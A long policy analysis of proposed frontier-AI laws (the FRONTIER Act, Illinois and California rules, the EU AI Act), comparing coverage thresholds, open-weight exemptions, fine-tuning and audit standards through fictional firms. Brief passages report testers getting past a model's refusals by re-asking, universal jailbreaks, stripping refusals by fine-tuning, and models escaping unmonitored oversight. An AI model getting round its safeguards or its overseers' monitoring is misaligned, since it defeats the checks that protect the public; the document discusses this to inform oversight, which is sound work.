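The federal drafters instead lowered their revenue threshold. Their June discussion draft had also set it at $500 million a year, as reported in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill's $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' figure. The bill therefore covers a company like Halden, which spends heavily but has modest sales. It would miss a rich company that had trained one frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI, though Illinois would cover it.

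The EU sets its main threshold at a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of American and European rules, notes that the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model directly. If Pellow sold its model in Europe, it would have to test the model for dangerous abilities, though it would have no obligations under any of the American laws.

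It is hard to determine how many models each threshold covers. CSIS cites counts by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that California's heavier duties would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. Tech Times expected the June draft to cover Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well.

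Three is best read as a minimum, because companies seldom publish their training compute, outsiders can estimate it for only some models, and the leading companies have released newer models since May. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators cannot get a firm estimate from public data of how many audits a bill would require each year.

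### What the threshold should measure

A compute threshold gives a developer time to hire an auditor before the run starts, but the auditor will examine rules, staff and records that the company uses for all its models. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that trained ten models at 9 × 10^25 operations each would not need an audit, though it might well have more to audit than one that trained a single model at 1.1 × 10^26.

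A test based on company spending handles that case better and is harder to evade, because a developer can trim one run by a tenth but cannot cut its AI budget below $1 billion without slowing everything it does. The drawback is that a spending test can cover too many companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that Michigan's H.B. 4668 uses spending alone, with no compute figure. CSIS suspects that the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million. But the bill's threshold of $100 million a year is not much for a large bank, so a test this low needs a careful definition of the models that count. Without one, auditors looking for catastrophic risk will also end up inspecting fraud detection systems.

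Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and it has already driven official attention. CSIS traces the White House's interest in reviewing models before release to Anthropic's Mythos, which in April 2026 could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. But capability works badly as a test of who is covered, because a company would have to train its model and run the dangerous-capability tests before it knew whether the law applied. Every small developer would then carry part of the burden that a threshold should spare it. A developer that wanted to avoid coverage would also have a reason to test half-heartedly, since a weak test also produces a low score.

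Officials can instead choose which models or companies to cover. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary federal reviews, has no compute figure and leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. Designation can catch cases that a formula would miss, such as a model that was cheap to train but has alarming test results. It also gives officials power over particular companies, including ones they dislike, and a company cannot plan around a designation before it is made. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year.

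Combining these tests would cover more gaps than using any one alone. A compute threshold suits a light duty, such as telling the government that a large run has begun, while a spending threshold suits the audit, because the audit examines the company. Officials could then designate the occasional dangerous developer below both thresholds, provided they had to give written reasons, cite test results and allow appeals.

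### How thresholds go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow as technology improves. Chips get cheaper, so more companies cross it with models that are no longer remarkable, which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep". Training methods also improve, so a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. A developer that needs 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would need 10^26 in 2027 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029, a quarter of the threshold.

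Some models below the size threshold already cause concern. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (October 2025) that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below SB 53's threshold. CAISI, the American AI safety institute, had tested them and found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

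The threshold need not fall every year, because an ability that was alarming in 2026 may matter less in 2029 if defenders have much stronger tools by then. This is plausible for hacking, since defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. It is much less plausible for help with making a pathogen, because vaccines and hospital capacity improve more slowly than software. A legislature worried mainly about biological weapons therefore has more reason to lower the threshold than one worried mainly about cyberattacks.

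Distillation also makes the operation count a weaker test. A developer has a large model answer millions of questions, then trains a small model on the answers, so that the small one picks up much of the large one's skill. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one 4 × 10^24, the small one appears to fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill counts the work that a developer does on a "preceding foundation model", but a new model trained on another's answers is not obviously a modification of it. The large model's developer would still need audits, but its framework would have to cover only its frontier models, which would not include the small one. A rival that distilled the large model through its public service might have no obligations under the bill.

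New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but legislators later dropped the clause. CSIS thinks they recognized that a rule naming only distillation would miss later techniques for producing small, powerful models.

Training compute does not include the computation used to run a finished model, however large. A developer can have the model reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. For a model with a trillion active weights, each token of output takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. A thousand attempts of a million tokens each would take 2 × 10^21 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the legal threshold, and might solve a problem that a single short attempt would not. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July tests also show that a model's effect depends partly on how many copies are running and whether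 they can work together. A legislature could respond by setting a lower compute threshold for companies that run models on a very large scale, or by relying more on company spending. Relying on spending would require changing the federal definition, which does not mention the cost of running models.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise any of its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether to raise them and publish the reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

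The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithms and hardware. Inflation and cheaper hardware are reasons to raise a threshold, but better algorithms are often a reason to lower one, which the Under Secretary has no power to do.

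There are decent arguments for the restriction. Deciding which companies must admit auditors is a serious power, and it is reasonable for Congress to keep for itself the decision to cover more of them. Startups and their investors would know that no official could bring them under the law by lowering the threshold. The number of models above 10^26 may grow from a handful to hundreds, so officials will probably need to raise the threshold more often than lower it, if only to keep scarce auditors working on the companies that matter most.

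The main argument against it is that the government could respond too slowly to new risks. If a method appeared that produced dangerous models at 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could respond, and passing a new law can take years. States could fill the gap only if the November revision, which allows stricter state laws, replaced the July text. Lobbying would also be lopsided, because companies could gain from every review but not lose.

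Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would also release Dunmore from every duty in the Act, despite its $14 billion in AI spending, because both of the higher tiers apply only to frontier developers. The criteria offer some protection, since a court could find that the increase was made without considering catastrophic risk. Congress could protect the audits more directly by covering any developer whose AI spending exceeds a certain figure, regardless of compute.

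California uses a slower process. From 2027, its Department of Technology will report every year on whether the definitions are still appropriate, and the legislature can then widen or narrow them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape the state's regime for years. A federal version could let officials lower a threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing after a year unless Congress confirmed it. This would allow a response within months and leave the lasting decision with Congress.

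## Keeping open-source and small-scale tools out of scope

Companies, universities and volunteers publish thousands of AI models and tools for anyone to download, and few legislators want to audit them all. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, an announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, that the bill would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The size thresholds already exclude most other developers. It is harder to decide how to treat a very large model that one of those companies gives away.

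### Open code, open weights and open data

A developer can publish a model's code, weights and training data, or keep any of them private. Code is the software that trains and runs the model, and someone who has only the code still needs data and many chips to produce a model. Weights are the finished model, so anyone who has them can run it and change it without asking the developer. Training data lets researchers check what the model learned from, including whether the developer left out papers on making pathogens more dangerous.

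Strictly, an open-source model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* uses the term this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but keeps the training data and code secret. Almost every well-known open model is only open-weight. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report. None supplied the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A law that exempted "open-source models" without defining the term could therefore exempt all of these models or none of them.

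Some open models are too large to count as small-scale tools. The files for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 chips.

### Size, and the fixed cost of an audit

A size threshold exempts any model whose training run was small, regardless of its license or who made it. The EU's guidelines use 10^23 operations as a rough line for calling a model general-purpose. Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above that line and another 126 that may be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The American threshold is a thousand times higher, and Epoch counted only three models above it in May 2026. A volunteer project that adapts a small model, or publishes a program for running models, falls far below the American threshold.

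Even the strongest open-weight model from an American company may fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon Ergo as the strongest. Raschka's catalog lists it with 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses about 55 billion on each token. At six operations per active weight per token, training on 20 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A long stage of reinforcement learning could have brought the total closer, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

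The best reason to exempt small projects is that much of an audit's cost is fixed. The auditor has to read the framework, interview staff, arrange secure access and write a report whether the model cost $10 million or $1 billion. If this work costs $2 million, it equals 20 percent of the budget for a $10 million project, 2 percent for a $100 million project and 0.2 percent for a $1 billion project. An additional fee of 0.1 percent of the budget, to cover the extra work on larger models, would raise these shares to 20.1, 2.1 and 0.3 percent.

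These numbers support the FRONTIER Act's high spending threshold. The Act requires yearly audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so three $2 million audits would cost at most 0.6 percent of that spending. But this figure understates the burden on companies that publish weights, because they earn little from models they give away. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed providers took 96 percent of model revenue from May to September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures reported by Tom's Hardware. If a release earns nothing, a $2 million audit bill could lead a company to keep the weights private.

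### License and role

The EU also exempts developers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use. Collecting personal data in return for access also ends the exemption, unless the developer does so strictly for security and without commercial gain.

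That limit is essential because a license changes what people may lawfully do with a model but does not affect what the model can do. If the exemption covered the largest models, a company could escape an audit by publishing its weights, and the only form of release that cannot be undone would get the least scrutiny.

An exemption by role depends on what a person or company did. Someone who only uses or hosts another developer's model did not choose the training data and has no records of the training run for an auditor to inspect. The FRONTIER Act needs no clause exempting them because its audits apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The bill mentions companies that only deploy models just once, in its section on state laws, where it leaves them out of the definition of a developer, so states could still regulate them.

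New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, also exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Universities seldom have the money for a frontier model, so the exemption leaves few such models uncovered, but a company could try to avoid the law by training its model through a cooperating university. For joint projects, the EU guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the model's provider, the AI Act's term for the company responsible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

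### Publishing the weights of a frontier model

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-source or open-weight models. The U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026 lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk.

Suppose Dunmore has been selling access to D4 and decides to publish its weights. It would have to publish a new report on D4, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, by the time it released the weights. The bill would not require an outside review before the release. The yearly auditor might arrive eleven months later and find that Dunmore had broken its promise to release D4 only behind filters, since filters on Dunmore's servers do not protect a downloaded copy. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but by then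 thousands of people might have the file. The IVO working at Dunmore could object in advance, but Dunmore could publish anyway unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

Unless it provides otherwise, such an order covers any model that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the restricted one, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. However, it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them. A stranger who has already downloaded D4 and works alone can apparently keep using it, even though the order covers his copy. It is less clear whether the order would bind a hosting site that learned of it and kept offering the file.

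| Text | Exemption for open models | Release of weights | People who fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None | Developer must publish a report by the time of release | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | By license, but not for systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk duties still apply | Become providers above a third of the original compute |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | None | Developer's safety duties came before release | Original developer stayed responsible, except for very large modifications |
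| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill, 2025) | None | Allowed only if the developer takes part in federal testing | Count as developers if they modify the system substantially |
| Executive Order 14409 reviews (voluntary) | Yes, according to press reports | No review | No review |

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes closest to requiring an outside check before release. Its definition of deployment explicitly includes open-source release. A developer that released a model without joining the Energy Department's testing program would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill would not require the model to pass the tests.

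In August 2026, the Trump administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its AI vetting. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption a day after officials met the leading companies. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check how it defined an open model. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* described the decision as a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

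### Whether the check must come first

A company that keeps its weights can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. When AISI's testers gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused, but they got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

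GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Closed models have weaknesses too. Researchers at Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, but those companies can fix the flaws. An auditor should therefore test a planned open release with its safeguards removed, because someone will soon run it that way, and should finish before the developer publishes anything.

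But an audit that delays or prevents releases would also take away the benefits of open weights. AISI lists several, including private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and safety research that needs direct access to weights, some of which AISI does itself. If only closed companies could afford to release strong models, their customers and researchers would depend on a few suppliers that can change or withdraw a model at will. During the July break-in, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that Hugging Face turned to open models because it could not access sufficiently capable closed ones.

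This argument is weaker against a law that covers only frontier models, because such a law would not affect a researcher working with weights that are already public. A few large companies would bear the cost, and they could still publish models that passed the audit.

American audits would also miss many of the models that people use. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. American auditors would have trouble inspecting those companies, though open weights let an institute examine a foreign model without its developer's consent. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released it, so the results could only warn people about a model that was already available. Requiring audits of American releases could push users toward unaudited foreign models.

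People also disagree about how much harm an open release would do. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that Anthropic's Mythos could have leaked without disaster. Anthropic had restricted the model in April because of its hacking ability. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, had since reached the same level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it".

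He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from any Firefox user who opened it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so he thinks a flaw alone does limited damage. But one quiet month is weak evidence, and it concerns only hacking, not biological weapons, against which defenses improve more slowly.

### When a ten-person firm fine-tunes a frontier model

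Suppose Dunmore publishes D4, and Corrin, a fictional ten-person firm that makes software for veterinary clinics, downloads it and fine-tunes it on clinical notes. Training D4 took 3 × 10^26 operations, while Corrin's fine-tuning takes 10^22, which 32 chips could complete in about four and a half days at the speed in the earlier example.

Two definitions in the FRONTIER Act leave it unclear whether Dunmore's compute counts against Corrin. A frontier model's total includes "computing for the original training run" and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means Corrin's model inherits D4's total and is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold, and Corrin itself used a thirty-thousandth of what Dunmore did, so it may not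 be a frontier developer.

The text supports both readings. I expect a court to prefer the narrower one, because the broad one makes anyone who adjusts a downloaded frontier model a frontier developer. If Corrin lost, it would have to publish a report on its model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It still would not need an auditor, because its revenue and spending are far too low.

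Pellow Motors has much more to lose. It spends heavily on AI but keeps its own models just below the threshold. Under the broad reading, fine-tuning one copy of D4 would put the company in the top tier, which requires both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. The Under Secretary must write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, but the bill defines that term by changes in how a model is deployed, so the criteria might not settle whose compute counts. California's SB 53 has a nearly identical sentence and leaves the same doubt.

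The EU settled this question in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For D4, that threshold is 10^26 operations, ten thousand times what Corrin used. If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25, according to Freshfields. For D4, this fallback would be thirty times lower than the actual threshold, so a modifier has good reason to ask the original provider for the compute figure. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines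 for GPAI Models*.

Congress could copy the one-third rule, but that would leave a gap if the bill otherwise counted only a company's own compute. A company could download a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and add 3 × 10^25 of its own, which is less than a third of the original. The resulting model would total 1.25 × 10^26 operations, but no one would count as its frontier developer. Congress could add the two amounts together whenever the modifier's own share exceeds a fixed figure, perhaps 10^25. This would close the gap without covering Corrin.

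Removing a model's refusals is the modification that matters most for safety, but it takes too little computing for any compute-based rule to cover it. Someone who does this to build a weapon will not hire an auditor either, so the duty has to fall on the company that publishes the weights. SB 1047 took this approach in its final text, which left the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers of open models objected that they could not control what others did with their work, and the final text limited the duty to shut a model down to copies the developer still controlled.

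### How far behind open models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models determines how much oversight an exemption for open-weight models would give up. Raschka measured the gap from the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. He notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer.

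Open models have been further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. AISI's tests in the summer found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on the public questions.

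Suppose auditors find in June that a closed model gives real help with a cyberattack, and its developer adds filters. If open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, anyone could download a similarly capable model without filters at some point between September and January. Under a blanket exemption for open weights, auditing the closed model would therefore only delay access to the ability by a few months. That delay has some value, since AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, but it is shorter than the year between compliance audits.

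The gap also suggests a narrower exemption. An open-weight model that is no better at dangerous tasks than models already free to download adds little risk, and auditing it would take up the time of scarce assessors. The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous here too. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons help "that is not publicly available", which a developer could read as excluding anything Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do. But the definition excuses public information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". Congress should choose one rule and state it plainly. Comparing a new model with other open models would avoid pointless audits, but it would let the world's least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

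## Choosing the standard a developer is judged against

After deciding which developers to cover, lawmakers must choose the standard auditors will use. An auditor can check whether a company kept its own rules, which is a compliance audit, or judge whether those rules are good enough, which is an adequacy assessment. Illinois chose compliance audits for every company it covers, while the FRONTIER Act would add an adequacy assessment for the largest.

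It is sensible to let companies write their own rules because they hold much of the technical expertise. Singer and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53, which inspired the Illinois law, lets frontier companies design their own risk practices for this reason. Checking a company against its own rules also takes less work. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation compares it to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, which is much faster than judging whether the argument is sound.

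### What a compliance auditor checks

The Illinois law and the federal bill share much of their wording, but their auditors would check different things. The federal auditor would check whether the developer complied with its published framework. The Illinois auditor would check compliance with the whole section of the law that deals with frameworks. That section also requires the developer to review its framework every year, justify material changes in public, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use. If Dunmore released D4 without the required report, an Illinois auditor would have to consider the omission, but a federal auditor could ignore it unless Dunmore had promised the report in its framework.

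The Illinois General Assembly listed ten topics for the framework, and a developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The topics include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, the security of its weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The federal bill lists nine topics and has no separate item on applying safeguards. Two of its items refer to "such mitigation", so the drafters may have left it out by mistake. Neither list sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer must explain how it chooses its thresholds but can set them high.

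Both texts require the same seven things in the auditor's report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and advice on avoiding them;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit;
- how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and any that its staff have;
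- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Neither text defines "substantially complied" or "material". Dunmore had promised to give no more than 50 people access to D4's weights, but the auditor found that 71 had it. She called the deviation material because a thief needs only one careless employee, but another auditor might have called it a paperwork lapse. The item on internal controls gives her some room to look beyond the company's promises. If Dunmore's head of safety has no power to make other departments follow the framework, she has to report that, even if the company has kept every promise so far.

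### What an adequacy assessor judges

Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would judge a developer's framework, its governance, and how it monitors and mitigates risks. The IVO's report must describe the scope, methods and limitations of the work, identify every failure, deficiency or material weakness, and recommend corrective actions. The IVO's lead partner signs the report and also certifies whether the work followed the regulations. After the developer explains what it will do about the findings, the lead partner signs a further opinion on whether those steps are enough.

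The developer must then send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's determination of whether the developer followed its own framework. The bill doesn't list that determination among the required contents of the IVO's report, but the IVO would still have to make it. Two outsiders would therefore judge a very large developer's compliance, and they might disagree.

The sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the IVO's benchmark as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The natural way to apply this definition is to compare two sums:

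*B* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

Here *B* is the model's expected benefit, each *p* is the chance of one kind of catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and each *L* is the harm that catastrophe would do. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, and an IVO could weigh benefits and risks less formally.

Only catastrophic risks count against the model, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the risk to be foreseeable and the model to contribute materially to the harm, and it excludes lawful federal activity.

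The single-incident rule leaves out harm spread across many incidents. If D4 helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but none would count. The Illinois definition is narrower in one respect, because its list of weapons does not include cyber weapons. If a human hacker directed D4 in an attack that shut down a power grid, the risk could count under the federal bill but probably not in Illinois.

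The bill does not define or limit benefits. An assessor could count every hour that D4 saves an office worker, and perhaps Dunmore's profits, while leaving out everyday frauds. This tilts the comparison toward finding a model's risk acceptable.

### The same facts under both standards

Suppose Dunmore, embarrassed by the finding that 71 people could open D4's weights, rewrites its framework. It replaces the limit of 50 people and the 50 percent threshold on the virus test with general statements. The bill allows this if Dunmore publishes a justification within 30 days. A year later, the compliance auditor and the IVO look at the same facts.

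| What happened at Dunmore | What the new framework promises | Compliance auditor | Adequacy assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 scored 62 percent on the virus test. Its filters were running, but outside biologists got past them in two hours. | Safeguards "appropriate to the risk" | Promise kept: a committee recorded that the filters were appropriate | Material weakness: the filters do not stop a determined attacker |
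| 71 people can open the weights, and 40 of them have not needed to all year. | Access only for staff with "a business need" | Promise kept: a manager approved each name | Material weakness: 40 people have access they do not need |
| Staff tested D4's hacking skills without monitoring it. | Monitoring "where practicable" | Promise kept: the team recorded that monitoring was impractical | Material weakness: monitoring was practical, and nobody would have noticed an escape |

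The compliance auditor reports that Dunmore has substantially complied. She might argue that a filter that fails in two hours is not "appropriate", but the framework has no standard to measure it against. She can criticize the access approvals in her assessment of internal controls, but that would not change her conclusion.

The IVO also has to weigh D4's benefits against its risk. Suppose it values the benefits at $4 billion a year and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that, with the current filters, someone will use D4 to start an epidemic that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, or $10 billion if the IVO values each death at $10 million, so D4 falls short of the standard. Better filters that cut the chance to 1 in 20,000 would reduce expected deaths to 50 a year and expected harm to $0.5 billion, which would be acceptable.

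### How sure the auditor has to be

Lawmakers also have to decide how much confidence an auditor's conclusion should provide. An auditor could read a list of names supplied by Dunmore, or check its logs for months, before reporting that the company restricts access to its weights. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show this difference. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust and look at more of the company.

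| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system through its programming interface, read documents that the company supplies, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
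| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Rerun some of the company's own tests, examine systems with safeguards removed, read decision and incident records | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model or decision, follow training runs and releases as they happen, account for computing use | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
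| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Use several independent teams, inspect sites without warning, test chips for tampering | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper very roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4. Even several million dollars a year is small for a company like Dunmore, which has spent $14 billion on AI in three years. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and recommends that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. In January it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its estimated date for AAL-2 has now passed, but that date depended on companies and auditors investing in standard methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets.

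Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act sets a level of assurance. Both require the compliance auditor to follow generally accepted practice, which hardly exists yet for frontier AI, and to describe the methods used. A three-week review and a six-month one could both meet the requirement, and a reader would have to study the methods to see which was more thorough. The lead auditor could state the level reached next to the signature.

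The federal adequacy assessment most resembles AAL-3, because the IVO would work continuously and could see unredacted records and systems. Congress would be asking for something close to what Brundage and colleagues described in January as very difficult. But greater confidence in an audit's findings would not make up for a weak standard. An AAL-4 audit of Dunmore's new framework could show almost beyond doubt that the company had kept its promises, but those promises mean very little.

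### Vague promises

Developers that write their own rules have a reason to keep them vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. In Illinois, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Dunmore risked such penalties under its earlier limit of 50 people, but its current wording, "a business need", carries almost no such risk.

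Developers' safety frameworks already contain loose language. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites, among other examples, a clause in Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. In its first framework, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative". The paper warns that reviews of such commitments could become box-ticking.

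Outside scorecards don't solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether their frameworks describe the necessary processes. According to the paper, a company could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch dangerous capabilities in time, and judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

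Some of the remedies are simple. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments, which specify what will trigger an action, such as Dunmore's old rule that a score above 50 percent would trigger filters. They also suggest that reviewers list the commitments that are too loose to check. An auditor who wrote "cannot determine" beside a vague promise would at least stop the company from advertising a clean result.

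The FRONTIER Act would provide a stronger remedy by requiring the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for every topic on the bill's list within 180 days of enactment, and to review them every year. These rules could require numerical thresholds, a named trigger for each safeguard and a cap on access to weights. Companies could still choose their own numbers, but the public could see and compare them.

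Under this remedy, the compliance auditor would check the company against its own framework, not against the government's requirements. If Dunmore's framework fell short of those requirements, the auditor could still report full compliance with it. An IVO might catch the problem, but only very large developers would have one. In Illinois, the auditor does check the framework's contents against the law, but no agency can write more detailed requirements. Congress could adopt the Illinois scope and have auditors check companies against both their frameworks and the regulations.

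A capable office would also have to write the requirements. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position only through a definition. If the rules were late or weak, the compliance audit would again depend on what each company chose to promise.

### Measuring adequacy

There is no agreed way to measure adequacy. According to Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is the voluntary one NIST published in 2023. California's working groups on standards for verifiers are meant to help fill this gap. In the Dunmore example, the estimated chance of an epidemic was 1 in 1,000. If the realistic range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected harm is between $1 billion and $100 billion a year, and D4 could pass or fail.

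Supporters of the bill see an advantage in leaving the measures open. King argues that technical criteria written into law today would be wrong for later models or would not apply to them at all. Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects that fixed rules would not keep up. Under the bill, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and explain how it would keep them current. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments.

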